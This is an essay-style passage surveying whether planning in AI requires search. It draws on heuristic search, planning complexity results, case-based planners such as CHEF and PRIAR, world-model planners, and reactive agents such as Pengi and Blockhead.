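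All four kinds of planner normally search in the broad sense, because they generate candidates and test them, so they aren't good examples of planning without any search. But they count against the simulation part of the search requirement, at least if simulation means following a course of action from one state to the next. A defender could loosen that part to include any reasoning about the effects of actions. The loosened version covers all four, but it no longer describes the chess program that made the requirement plausible.

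### The perfect-heuristic argument

A better heuristic means less search. On the three-block puzzle, breadth-first search may have to expand nine states before it generates the goal. A* expands only three if its heuristic is the length of the shortest solution to the problem without delete lists: the start and the two states between it and the goal.

Now suppose the heuristic is perfect. Let h*(s) be the true cost of the cheapest plan from state s. In every state from which the goal is reachable, there is at least one action a for which

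h*(s) = c(a, s) + h*(f(a, s))

A planner that always takes such an action goes straight to the goal, as Geffner noted of A*, but it still looks one step ahead to compare the available moves. In the three-block puzzle, it predicts the results of three moves at the start, six when all the blocks are on the table, and three when B is on C, for a total of 12 predictions to find a three-move plan.

A policy removes the need for even these. A planner can derive the policy from the perfect heuristic and the transition function, and can recover the heuristic by following the policy to the goal and adding up the costs. The policy and the heuristic hold the same information and lead to the same plans. A planner with the policy needs the transition function again only if it has to write out the plan in advance, because it must then know which state comes next.

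Perfect heuristics are rare, and known complexity results make it very unlikely that a fast one exists for every planning problem. But in some domains, planners need little or no search. *Classical Planning* notes that a planner can solve any blocks problem without backtracking if it builds each tower from the bottom up, although its plans may be longer than necessary. The planner on NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft similarly eliminated most of its search by achieving goals in an order that never required it to undo one. This made it fast enough to control the spacecraft in real time.

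If planning requires search, methods must stop counting as planning somewhere between breadth-first search and a policy that acts without searching. One possible boundary is the point at which the planner no longer has to abandon a line it has started. But HSP breaks ties at random, so it might go straight to the goal on one run and have to start again on another. Under this criterion, it would have planned only on the second run.

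A defender can instead say that planning stops when the planner no longer compares the results of different actions. This draws a clear boundary between the perfect heuristic and the policy. But suppose there are two tables for the three-block puzzle, one listing how many moves each state is from the goal and the other listing the best move in each state. By this criterion, only a program using the first table plans, because it has to compare successors. Since the two tables are equivalent, it is hard to see why the choice between them should determine whether a program plans.

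Requiring explicit search and lookahead also excludes programs that specialists treat as planners. *State-Space Planning* presents a fast algorithm for stacking containers as a planning algorithm for a single domain. The algorithm follows fixed rules, much like the rule-follower in the block puzzle. It keeps track of the state after each move but never compares the results of two moves.

The source of the heuristic is a more promising place to draw the line. Both tables come from earlier work, and both become useless if the problem changes, for example if the surface under the blocks has room for only two. HSP computes its heuristic from the description of the actions each time it reaches a new state, which takes more than 80% of its running time. If the description changes, so does its next plan. So even when HSP goes straight to the goal, it is working out an answer rather than reading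 one off, and much of the lookahead takes place inside the heuristic.

On this view, a system plans if it uses a model of its actions at decision time to work out what to do. HSP, Graphplan, and the partial-order and satisfiability planners qualify, but the two tables don't. The container-stacking algorithm is a borderline case because it predicts the results of its moves but chooses them by rules that would fail if the actions changed. The criterion is reasonable, but it keeps only the timing condition and a loose form of simulation. It doesn't require a planner to predict the results of several courses of action and choose between them.

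## Arguments that planning cannot do without search

Many planning programs search, but that doesn't show that planning requires search. Two arguments are meant to prove this requirement without relying on how any particular program works. The novelty argument starts from the fact that nobody can prepare an answer for every situation, and the complexity argument from a mathematical result about how hard planning problems can be.

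### The novelty argument

1. Stored responses, such as habits and remembered plans, cover only familiar situations.
2. A planner must also cope with unfamiliar ones.
3. In an unfamiliar situation, a system has to work out afresh what its actions would lead to.
4. Therefore a planner must simulate courses of action and compare them.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a similar argument in the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He argues that people use a mental model of the world to plan in "a new situation that you've never faced before", while language models need training for every situation they may encounter.

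The second premise is reasonable, since a system that only repeats old plans is of little use when anything changes. The first is weaker, because a system can store methods as well as answers. Ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways, which gives about 3.5 quadrillion pairs of start and goal, too many to store a solution for each. But one short method works for every pair, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up.

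Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, point out that this method takes at most two moves per block and that planning time grows in proportion to the size of the problem. The method never gets stuck, because every tower has a clear block on top and, when towers are built from the bottom up, no finished part has to come down again. It gives the shortest plan for the three-block puzzle.

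A system that follows this method can solve a problem nobody has seen before just by tracking the blocks, without considering alternative moves. So the argument's conclusion doesn't follow, even for new problems.

The method can be wasteful. If a tower of fifty blocks is correct except that the top two are in the wrong order, the method takes 98 moves to fix it when four would be enough. The rule-follower from the block puzzle avoids this by leaving well-placed blocks alone. Gupta and Nau describe an algorithm much like it, which also doesn't search, and prove that its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest.

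A defender can reply that another arrangement of blocks is not really a new situation, because the rules are the same. If the rules change so that the table has room for only two stacks, the table-first method fails at once because there is nowhere to put C. A search program with the new rule in its model finds that it can reach only four arrangements, including the starting one, and that none of them is the tower, so it can correctly report that no plan exists.

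This kind of novelty makes the argument persuasive. The search program can handle it because, like HSP, it works from a description of the actions. But so do Graphplan and the partial-order planners, which do not simulate one future state after another. The example therefore supports the need for a model more strongly than the need to simulate and compare sequences of actions.

### The complexity argument

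Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer with unlimited time can solve it using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a computer can quickly translate every problem in the class into any one of them. A fast method for one would therefore give a fast method for all problems in PSPACE, where "fast" means that the running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length.

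Computer scientists generally assume that no fast method can solve every planning problem, although Bylander notes that this was unproven. If they are right, habits, rules and stored answers will each fail on some problems, because they are fast methods. A defender of the search requirement concludes that a system without search cannot handle planning in general, and so does not really plan.

However, the same limit applies to systems that search. Bylander states that the results hold whether a planner is deliberative, reactive or case-based, and remarks that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. If a planner had to solve every STRIPS problem in a reasonable time, then on the usual assumption nothing would be a planner. If it has to solve only some of them, the theorem doesn't show that doing so requires search.

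The theorem also does not show that a slow method must enumerate sequences of actions. The proof that planning is in PSPACE uses a procedure that starts in the middle. To find out whether four moves can turn the starting arrangement into the tower, the procedure picks a possible halfway arrangement, then checks whether two moves lead from the start to that arrangement and two more from there to the tower. It splits each of these checks in half again, and if either fails, it tries another halfway arrangement.

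This saves memory because the procedure stores only a few states at once, even when the plan would be too long to write down. A problem with 100 facts has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30, and its shortest plan could in principle pass through a large share of them. The procedure is still search in the broad sense, and would be far too slow to be practical, but it doesn't simulate courses of action from the present onwards.

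The other half of the proof gives even less support to the claim that planning requires search. Bylander shows how to turn any computer program that runs in limited memory into a planning problem. Three actions represent each step of the program, and a plan exists exactly when the program ends by accepting its input. Until the program halts, only one action at a time has any effect, so a planner that steps through the actions never has to choose between two futures. These problems are hard because the single sequence of actions can be enormously long. They are therefore evidence that some planning takes a great deal of computation, but not that it requires comparing alternatives.

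We can infer little about any one domain from a result about all planning problems. According to *Classical Planning*, finding some plan is easy in many domains, including the blocks world and air cargo, even though air cargo has enormous search trees.

### Finding the shortest plan

The argument that planning requires search is stronger when the plan has to be as short as possible. Gupta and Nau prove that finding shortest plans in the blocks world is *NP-hard*, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think this is impossible.

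The difficulty comes from *deadlocks*. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can move straight to its goal position, because each is on top of the block where the other has to go. One of them has to be moved to the table first. Either choice gives a three-move plan in this example, but when many deadlocks overlap, the choice affects the length of the plan.

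In one of their examples, with 13 blocks, moving a certain block to the table breaks three deadlocks, while moving any other available block would break only two. Yet every plan that includes this move takes at least 16 moves, and 15 are enough without it. A planner that always breaks the most deadlocks will therefore miss the shortest plan, but one that looks further ahead can find it.

Simple rules solve the three-block puzzle in the fewest moves because it contains no deadlocks. This surprised researchers, who had used the puzzle for years to illustrate how one goal can interfere with another. Gupta and Nau found that this interference is easy to handle and that the difficulty in such puzzles comes from deadlocks.

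None of this makes search necessary for planning, because a plan doesn't have to be the shortest possible. HSP's plans were often long, but it was still considered a planner. Long plans don't always require search either. Gupta and Nau show that some blocks problems need plans as long as those for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle if the blocks differ in size and the table has limited room. In that puzzle, 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves, but a simple rule gives them all: move all but the largest disc out of the way, move the largest, and put the others back on top, using the same rule for each smaller stack.

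### Plans for a whole class of problems

The table-first method is an example of a *generalized plan*, which solves a whole family of problems. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, describe how researchers now use language models to write such plans as code. In the original approach, a language model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a program. The researchers run the program on problems the model has not seen and return any errors for the model to correct.

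This works very well in some domains, but in others the strategy itself is wrong, so better code doesn't help. In a newer version, the language model first writes the strategy as pseudo-code, a rough outline of a program, and works through it on sample problems to catch mistakes before writing the real program.

A defender of the search requirement could say that the planning lies in finding the strategy, and that whoever follows it is only carrying it out. This objection has some force, since finding the strategy takes all the ingenuity. But the inventor of the table-first method never considered most of the problems it solves. When a program uses the method to write out 98 moves for a tower of fifty blocks, it produces that sequence for the first time, in the right order, before anyone touches a block. If only the inventor planned, then nobody planned that sequence.

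Finding a strategy may not involve the required search through courses of action. A language model that writes and tests several programs is searching through programs instead. A person can also see that the table-first method must work by noticing that there is always a clear block to move and that nothing built from the bottom up has to come down. It seems more natural to count both finding a strategy and applying it as planning, since finding it is planning for a whole class of problems and applying it is planning for a single case. The search requirement excludes applying a strategy and doesn't always include finding one.

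### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes two ways for a system to act. In Mode-1, the system estimates the state of the world, and a policy turns that estimate directly into an action. In Mode-2, which LeCun associates with reasoning and planning, the system proposes a sequence of actions and predicts the result with a *world model*, a trained network. It scores the predicted result and changes the sequence to improve the score. LeCun explains in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* that the part that proposes actions finds a sequence with the best expected score and outputs its first action. The approach comes from optimal control, a branch of engineering.

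*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives an exact form for systems of the kind LeCun favours. An encoder, enc, turns an observation x into a list of numbers z that leaves out unnecessary detail. A predictor g then works out the effect of each action a:

z₀ = enc(x₀)

zₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ, aₜ)

Planning means choosing the actions a₀ to a_T₋₁ that make the final prediction z_T as close as possible to the encoded goal, by minimising

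‖z_T − enc(x_goal)‖²

The system starts with random actions and adjusts them. For example, a cart might have to move 10 metres in two pushes. A first plan of 2 and 3 metres leaves it 5 metres short, for a squared error of 25. Because the predictor is a smooth function, the system can calculate that both pushes should be longer. A second plan of 3 and 4 metres cuts the squared error to 9, and further adjustments bring the total to 10 metres.

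This procedure simulates the future and chooses based on the simulation, but it works on only one draft at a time, so it considers alternatives only if successive drafts count as alternatives. Methods that try many action sequences at once and keep the best meet the search requirement more clearly, but *LeWAM* (2026) notes that this can take a very large number of simulations. LeWAM, a world-model system for robots, can instead refine action sequences from a learned policy or carry them out unchanged. If planning requires search, the same network plans when it refines the sequences but not when it carries them out unchanged.

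In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun criticised systems that act without this kind of prediction. His slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), describe agents built on language models as mapping states to actions, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences is "a very bad way to produce an action".

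That is a sensible warning about safety and reliability, but a system with no separate world model might still predict consequences inside the network that chooses its actions. Experiments would have to show whether any system does this. The slides also credit "any house cat" with planning complex actions. People infer from cats' behavior that they plan, without first finding a search procedure in their brains. LeCun may be right that cats simulate the results of their actions, but their skill alone doesn't prove it.

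"There's no search in a pure LLM," he says in the conversation with Manyika, but he concedes that some systems reason through search by having a language model generate many candidates and a second network choose the best. So his objection doesn't cover everything built on a language model. World-model planners are also not yet proven. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the performance of earlier systems of this type as "promising yet still limited".

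### The engineering case

Katz and colleagues defend search on practical grounds. They want planners to be *sound*, meaning every plan returned works, and *complete*, meaning the planner finds a plan whenever one exists. Early attempts to have a language model write a whole plan at once succeeded only on simple problems. Researchers then built searches in which a language model proposed the next states and recognised the goal. Because every step needed a slow call to the model, they limited the depth and width of these searches. This made the searches neither sound nor complete, and they were often no more accurate despite the extra computation.

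Katz and colleagues recommend using the language model only once, to write code that generates the next states and recognises the goal. Engineers can test this code before an ordinary search program runs it as many times as needed. They also cite a 2025 comparison in which GPT-5 solved almost as many problems on existing domains as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. GPT-5 used vastly more computing power than LAMA, and it did worse when the researchers disguised what the names in the problems meant. Newer language models may do better, but disguised names don't affect a conventional planner because it uses only the formal description.

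This is a good reason to build search into a planner for unfamiliar domains, especially if it has to recognise when no plan exists. In the example with room for two stacks, the search program could rule out a solution because it had checked every arrangement it could reach. But the table-first method gives the same guarantees without search in the ordinary blocks world, where it is both sound and complete. Katz and colleagues write only that finding a plan "often requires search", and suggest combining ready-made policies with search in domains where policies alone are not enough.

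### A weaker requirement

The novelty argument shows that a planner needs a usable model if the rules can change. For example, if a table has no room left and a system keeps putting blocks on it, the system has not adapted, even if it solved many problems before.

The complexity argument is that a planner for a very wide range of problems can't rely on a fixed, small amount of computation. It must be able to spend more time on harder problems, and on some of them it will have to give up or accept a poor plan. In practice, search is the most common way to use that extra time, and often the best available.

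A general-purpose planner therefore needs both a model and the ability to keep working when a problem is hard. A program that used the table-first method whenever there was enough room, and searched only when there wasn't, would meet this requirement even while following the simple rule.

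## Plan reuse and case-based planning

Like the retriever in the block puzzle, a *case-based planner* starts from a file of old plans, but it can change them. It retrieves the plan for a similar problem, adapts it to the new problem, tests the result, repairs any faults, and stores the repaired plan for later use. If such a system can plan without simulating and comparing sequences of actions, the search requirement is false.

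Retrieval selects one old plan from many, and adaptation changes that plan's steps until the plan achieves the new goal. Hanks and Weld, in *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, count some superficial changes, such as swapping names, as part of retrieval. Critics who say that language models only retrieve plans mean that the models do not adapt them.

### CHEF and the soggy broccoli

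Kristian Hammond built CHEF in the 1980s to create Szechwan recipes. In an example from the website CogSci Summaries, someone orders stir-fried beef with broccoli, which isn't in CHEF's recipe library. The library does have broccoli with tofu and beef with green beans. Both meet the same number of goals, so CHEF starts from the one that leaves less work to do, the beef with green beans.

CHEF replaces the green beans with broccoli, and a rule about broccoli adds a step to chop it. The new recipe cooks the beef and broccoli together. CHEF then simulates the recipe using rules about what happens to food, and the broccoli comes out soggy.

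The program traces the causes. Beef gives off liquid as it fries, and broccoli loses its crispness when cooked in liquid, so one part of the step spoils a condition that another part needs. CHEF has general repair strategies for each type of causal fault. One for this type is to split the step, so the new recipe is to fry the broccoli alone, take it out, fry the beef, and put the broccoli back.

CHEF stores the repaired beef with broccoli recipe along with the features that predict soggy vegetables: meat, a crisp vegetable and stir-frying. A later order for chicken with snow peas has all three, so CHEF predicts the problem before it looks for a recipe. It then retrieves the repaired recipe, which already cooks the meat and vegetables separately.

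CHEF meets some parts of the search requirement, but at different stages. It first compares two old recipes without simulating them. Later it simulates one new recipe, which it doesn't compare to any other, and the simulation affects what it does next.

It's also unclear whether the simulation counts as lookahead. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, describe it as a test that CHEF applies to a modified plan. Hanks and Weld write that CHEF executes the plan and repairs it if execution fails. If the simulator stands in for a real kitchen, CHEF discovers that the broccoli is soggy by cooking it. It then predicts the problem with snow peas by recognising familiar features, without running a simulation.

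### Keeping the reasons

Kambhampati and Hendler object that CHEF's rules change a recipe without using any information about why each step is there, so the resulting plans can be wrong even by CHEF's own knowledge. Their system, PRIAR, stores those reasons as links from a fact, either true at the start or made true by a step, to the later step or goal that needs it. When the problem changes, PRIAR checks for reasons that no longer hold, removes steps that no longer serve a purpose, and marks the gaps, which an ordinary planner then fills.

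In one example, the old plan stacks three blocks on a table by putting B on C and then A on B. The new problem has five blocks. At the start, K is on I, L is on M, and J is on the table. The goal is to have L on K, K on J and J on I, with nothing on M.

If K, J and I replace A, B and C, the old plan becomes "J onto I, then K onto J". Two of its reasons fail, because I is not clear and K is not on the table. The planner also has two new goals, to put L on K and to clear M. It first has to put K somewhere, and a heuristic picks the table because this disturbs the fewest recorded reasons. The two old moves then work, and moving L onto K achieves both new goals.

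PRIAR took 5.2 seconds on this problem when it reused the three-block plan, and 12.4 seconds when it planned from scratch. Over about 80 sets of trials in the blocks world, reuse saved 79% of the planning time on average. The largest savings came on the hardest problems. One 12-block problem took 1,759 seconds from scratch but 77 seconds when PRIAR started from a three-block plan.

These savings are partly due to a weak planner. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, note that as problems grow, PRIAR slows down much faster when planning from scratch than when modifying an old plan. The test problems also had a single tower as their goal, so simple rules could have solved them quickly without any old plan.

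PRIAR also uses search. If the planner can't fill the gaps in the old plan, it can backtrack past that plan and explore any other part of the search space. The old plan affects where the search starts and which options the planner tries first.

### Replaying old decisions

Prodigy/Analogy, which Veloso describes in *Planning for Complex Tasks*, stores the decisions that led to a plan, including the goal behind each action and the alternatives that failed. On a new problem, the system repeats those decisions, checking whether the reason for each still holds. It skips steps whose results are already true and does new planning if an action isn't possible yet. It can also combine several old cases that each cover some of the new goals.

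Veloso tested Prodigy/Analogy on 1,000 transport problems with up to 20 goals each. With a limit of 350 seconds per problem, it solved all of them, while the underlying planner without old cases solved 458. On those 458, Prodigy/Analogy was 3.6 times as fast overall, and about 38 times as fast on the problem where reuse helped most. Its plans were shorter on 211 of these problems, equally long on 168, and longer on 79.

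Over all 1,000 problems, reuse cut the total time from about 211,000 seconds to about 39,500, a 5.3-fold speedup. About 190,000 seconds of the larger figure comes from counting each of the 542 failures at the time limit, so the real advantage in running time was probably greater. However, these totals seem to leave out the time spent finding suitable old cases.

Veloso describes the benefit of replay as "proposal and validation of choices versus generation and search of possible alternatives". When every old decision still applies, the system follows one line of decisions to the end without comparing it with any alternative. A defender of the search requirement can point out that the planner built its library by solving simpler problems with search, but that search took place before decision time.

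### Where renaming ends

A system can solve the three-block puzzle by reusing an old plan, without considering any alternative moves. Suppose its library contains a problem with blocks P, Q and R, where R starts on P and the goal is to have P on Q and Q on R. The stored plan is to put R on the table, Q onto R, and P onto Q. Replacing P, Q and R with A, B and C gives the solution to the three-block puzzle.

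A planner that reuses an old plan still has to match the objects in the old problem with those in the new one. There are six ways to match three blocks with three others, and only one fits both the start and the goal. With eight blocks there are 40,320. Nebel and Koehler say that the general matching routine in Hanks and Weld's program, SPA, tries every mapping, and they prove that finding the best match is NP-hard, even for blocks problems if the goal has several towers. Retrieval can therefore involve a lot of search, but it is a search through ways to match objects, while the search requirement is about courses of action.

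If a fourth block, D, stands on the table and the goal doesn't mention it, the old plan still works. If D has to go on top of the finished tower, the system only needs to add one move at the end.

But if D starts on top of C, the old plan fails at its first step, because C can't move. D could go to the table or onto B. Either move frees C, so both repairs look equally good until the old plan's second step, which puts B onto C. If D is on B, it has to move again before that step, and the plan takes five moves instead of four. A system can discover this by trying both repairs and following the old plan forward from each, which is a small search of the kind the requirement describes.

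A simple rule that always moves an obstructing block to the table would also have produced the four-move plan, without comparing anything. CHEF relies on this sort of knowledge when it splits a cooking step. Whether adaptation needs search therefore depends on how much repair knowledge the system has.

### Adaptation as search

SPA adapts an old plan without special repair rules. It searches through unfinished plans as a partial-order planner does, but starts from the old plan instead of an empty one. It can add to the plan, or undo an earlier decision and try the alternatives. Because it can get back to the empty plan this way, it will eventually find a solution if one exists, however unsuitable the old plan was.

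On this view, planning from scratch is a special case of adaptation, with no old plan to use. Hanks and Weld also estimate when adaptation takes less search. If there are b options at each point and a plan takes n decisions, planning from scratch takes about bⁿ search steps. An adapter has one extra option at each point, undoing something, so making k changes takes about (b + 1)ᵏ steps.

With three options at each of ten decisions, planning from scratch involves a search of size 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Adapting an old plan involves a search of size 4⁷, or 16,384, if it needs seven changes, and 4⁸, or 65,536, if it needs eight. Adaptation is therefore worthwhile here only if the old plan needs no more than seven changes. Hanks and Weld offer the formula as a rough guide, but it shows that they regard adaptation as a search that may be shorter than planning from scratch.

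### When an old plan makes things harder

Nebel and Koehler prove that keeping as much of an old plan as possible, which they call *conservative* modification, can be harder than planning from scratch. For some planning problems, a fast method can find a plan from scratch, but finding one that keeps a given number of old steps is NP-complete, even if the old and new goals differ by a single fact.

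The proof can be illustrated with pairs of lamps that all start on. The old plan switches every lamp off, but the new goal needs at least one lamp on in each pair and at least one in each of several other groups. A planner that starts from scratch can leave all the lamps on. A conservative planner keeps as many of the old steps as it can, so it tries to switch off one lamp in every pair and has to choose which ones so that every group still has a lamp on. If the two lamps in a pair stand for "true" and "false", this is a standard NP-complete logic problem.

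Nebel and Koehler also show that reuse can't guarantee a speed-up on hard planning problems, even if the system can discard any amount of the old plan. Adjusting a plan for a small change must sometimes be hard. Otherwise, a planner could start with an empty plan and no goals, then add one goal at a time and adjust the plan after each, solving any hard problem through a short series of easy changes.

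This is a worst-case result, and old plans may still help in practice. But Nebel and Koehler got mixed results when they tested SPA on problems with eight blocks. Reuse saved time when the old and new problems were very similar. When their starting arrangements were less alike, modifying an old plan sometimes took more than five times as long as making a new one. The tests left out SPA's special aids for the blocks world, so they show only how it performs with general methods.

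Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau argued in *On the Complexity of Plan Adaptation by Derivational Analogy* (2002) that the result about conservative modification doesn't apply to systems that replay decisions. In their example, two packages have to reach the same place. In the old plan, one truck picks up the first package and drives to a meeting point, where a second truck brings the other package. The first truck then delivers both.

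In the new problem, the second truck is unavailable. Replay takes the first truck to the meeting point and stops, because the other package isn't there. The system then plans the rest from scratch or looks for another case. A conservative planner would send the truck to collect the missing package, bring it to the meeting point, and continue with the old plan. Replay doesn't involve this effort to save old steps, so it avoids the extra difficulty.

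Au and colleagues calculate that replay reduces the search space from about bᵈ to bᵈ⁻ˡ, where b is the number of options per decision, d is the number of decisions in a solution, and l is the number of replayed decisions kept in the final plan. With three options and ten decisions, keeping six old decisions leaves 3⁴, or 81, possibilities instead of 59,049. In the worst case, none are kept and the search space is as large as when planning from scratch. The calculation doesn't include the work of finding a good case.

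The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nebel and Koehler had already written that existing reuse systems were not conservative and used old plans only as a guide. Both papers accept that reusing an old plan can save a great deal of search or may save none, depending on how good the plan is.

### What it means to call these systems planners

Researchers call all these systems planners. Nebel and Koehler call planning entirely by modifying old plans "planning from second principles" and contrast it with planning from scratch. This is good evidence that specialists don't use "planning" only for building a plan from nothing. It is weaker evidence that planning can happen without search, because people often name a program after its job. For example, users would still call a program a route planner if it looked up every answer in a table.

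Most of the systems also search when an old plan doesn't fit. SPA always treats adaptation as search, PRIAR passes the gaps in an old plan to a planner that can backtrack, and Prodigy/Analogy plans afresh when replay fails. These systems show that planning can begin from memory, which is consistent with the view that planning requires search.

CHEF is a harder case for the defender. It produces a new sequence of cooking steps by working out why the last one failed, and a different cause would lead to a different repair. Yet it has only one draft at a time and never compares the results of two. LeCun's world-model planners also improve a single draft until its predicted result is good enough, so a defender who counts their successive drafts as alternatives can't dismiss CHEF's as mere recipe editing. But when CHEF receives an order that is already in its library, it can just read out the recipe,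 and that lookup isn't planning even if the program is called a planner.

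## Reactive agents and policies worked out in advance

CHEF can retrieve a stored recipe only because a person or CHEF itself worked it out earlier. In the mid-1980s, several researchers built agents that neither made plans nor stored them. Others proposed working out a response to every situation before the agent started. Both kinds of agent act without searching at the moment of choice, so if either kind plans, planning does not require search at that moment.

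### Brooks's layered robots

Most mobile robots in the mid-1980s built a model of the room from their sensors, planned a route with the model, and then carried out the plan. The robot in Rodney Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) instead had layers of control, each able to turn sensor readings into movement. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. The next made it wander by choosing a new heading every ten seconds or so, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override the output of a lower one, but the lower layers kept running.

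Suppose such a robot is wandering across a laboratory and meets a chair. The wandering layer supplies a heading, the lowest layer pushes the robot away from the chair, and the robot curves around it. No part of the robot computes a route around the chair, and Brooks did not work one out when he built the robot, although an observer might call the path a detour.

Brooks still allowed for planning. A memo version, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), lists eight layers, starting with "avoid objects", "wander" and "explore". The seventh is "plan changes to the world". In this design, planning is added to a robot that can already get around without it.

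### How Pengi chooses an action

Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar case in *Pengi* (1987), which describes a program of the same name that plays the video game Pengo. In the game, a penguin fights bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something. The part of Pengi that picks actions is a fixed circuit with no memory of its own. A visual system supplies its input and can keep a few markers on things that matter at the moment, such as the bee the penguin is chasing.

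Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, work through a situation in which no cube is in line with the bee. A cube to the penguin's right would come into line if it slid across and stopped against a second cube. A conventional planner would produce four steps: go to the left side of the first cube, kick it, go to its top side, and kick it again. It would then have to keep checking that nothing had spoiled the plan.

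Pengi performs the same four actions without the list. If a cube next to the penguin is in line with a bee and the way is clear, the penguin kicks it. If such a cube is nearby, the penguin moves towards it. If no cube is in line but two cubes form the right pattern, the penguin heads for the one it can kick against the other. Pengi takes the last step because a bee is now in line with the cube, whereas a planner would take it because it is the fourth step in the plan. If the bee flies off halfway through, Pengi does something else.

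Pengi predicts where a moving cube will stop, although Agre and Chapman insist that it "constructs no plans and does no simulation". Its visual system starts at the cube, moves along the cube's path, and drops a marker on the first object it meets. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, concedes that the line between such routines and simulation is less clear than it looks. He adds that Pengi also looks ahead because he and Chapman designed its tactics around what tends to happen next in the game.

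Pengi arguably meets the simulation condition at decision time, for one event at a time. It doesn't work out where several sequences of actions would lead and rank them, so it fails the search requirement on alternatives and comparison.

Agre compares Pengi's method to the difference reduction of the General Problem Solver, carried out in the world instead of in memory. Each kick removes a difference between the present situation and one in which the bee is dead. The drawback is that the penguin can't take back a kick that sends away its only useful cube, whereas a program searching in memory can simply abandon a bad line of search.

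Pengi is weak evidence against the search requirement, because its designers agree that it doesn't plan. They think the phrase "reactive planning" contradicts itself, and that the word "planning" should at least imply a plan. Pengi instead challenges the assumption that purposeful behaviour has to come from planning. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) dispute even this challenge, rejecting the claim that symbolic theories, which centre on planning, have no place in explaining everyday activity.

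### A response for every situation

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, kept the planner but ran it before the robot acts. The planner uses a description of the available actions to build a *universal plan*, which specifies a response to every situation the robot might meet. The robot then only has to check which situation it is in. The written policy for the three-block puzzle is a small universal plan.

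Schoppers's example was a blocks world in which a baby sometimes knocks the blocks over. An ordinary plan fails as soon as the baby interferes, but a robot with a universal plan looks up the new arrangement and carries on.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected in 1989 that such plans would be far too big. He assumed an agent with n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and a motors that are each on or off. If the sensors vary independently, there are 2^n possible situations, and the agent can respond to each in 2^a ways. The number of different universal plans is therefore

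(2^a)^(2^n)

Now suppose that a circuit of g gates has to represent the plan. Each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types. Each gate input and each motor takes its signal from one of the g gates or n sensors. There are then at most

16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits, and if this number is smaller than the number of plans, some plans have no circuit of that size.

With ten sensors and one motor there are 2^1024 plans, and circuits of up to 62 gates can represent fewer than one in twenty of them. The corresponding size is about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 20 million for 30. Ginsberg concluded that a typical universal plan grows exponentially with the number of sensors, so an agent has to think between sensing and acting.

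Ginsberg made an exception for tasks like video games, where an agent can get by with a small circuit that is sometimes wrong. But such an agent can't do better by thinking for longer, and he suggested that the ability to do so separates cognitive from noncognitive behaviour.

Ginsberg noticed that the counting argument also applies to planners, since a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. No machine of modest size can produce most of the possible ways of matching actions to situations, whether or not it searches. He exempted planners because of "an intuitive sense" that people solve such problems by figuring out what to do, and that machines could do the same.

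### Chapman's Blockhead

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count covers arbitrary functions, while real tasks have structure. He argued that the same counting argument would make vision impossible, because the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. He also pointed out that Pengi's visual markers serve as a small memory, so it doesn't always respond the same way to the same input. He therefore rejected the common description of Pengi as reactive.

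Ginsberg had proposed the test case of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! (362,880) possible arrangements. In one day, Chapman wrote a program that copies any stack it can see. He called it Blockhead. Philosophers use the same name for an imaginary machine that looks up every answer in an enormous table, but Chapman's program works in nearly the opposite way.

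Blockhead uses five markers. It puts the first on the bottom block of the stack to copy, reads the letter, and puts the second on another block with that letter. It moves the third to the top of any pile on that block, then moves the pile to the table one block at a time, using the fourth marker to locate the table. Then it places the matching block on the copy, which has the fifth marker, and moves the first marker up to the next letter.

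Chapman ran Blockhead on 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. Apart from its visual system, Blockhead needs only 152 gates, and it acts correctly in every arrangement. It can be so small because it ignores almost everything about an arrangement, such as which particular blocks are on top of the one it is digging out.

This answers Ginsberg's example but not his general worry. Like the table-first method, Blockhead works because building stacks has a simple solution, and Chapman admitted that Pengi cannot recognize some kinds of new situation. Schoppers (1994) quantified the effect of structure in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*. N blocks have about N^N arrangements, but his universal plans grow only in proportion to N³ because they use variables instead of naming each block. For ten blocks, N^N is ten billion and N³ is a thousand.

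### Selman's limit on compact plans

In 1994 Bart Selman proved that some planning problems almost certainly lack the structure for a small universal plan that always takes the shortest route. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) describes his result and extends it to universal plans that may reach the goal by any route.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. A puzzle has n statements, each true or false, and conditions such as "the first is true, or the third is false, or the fourth is true". For a given n, the actions and the goal are always the same, and the starting state records which conditions the puzzle contains. One kind of action sets a statement to true or false, and another ticks off a condition that those choices make true. The goal is to tick off every condition, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution.

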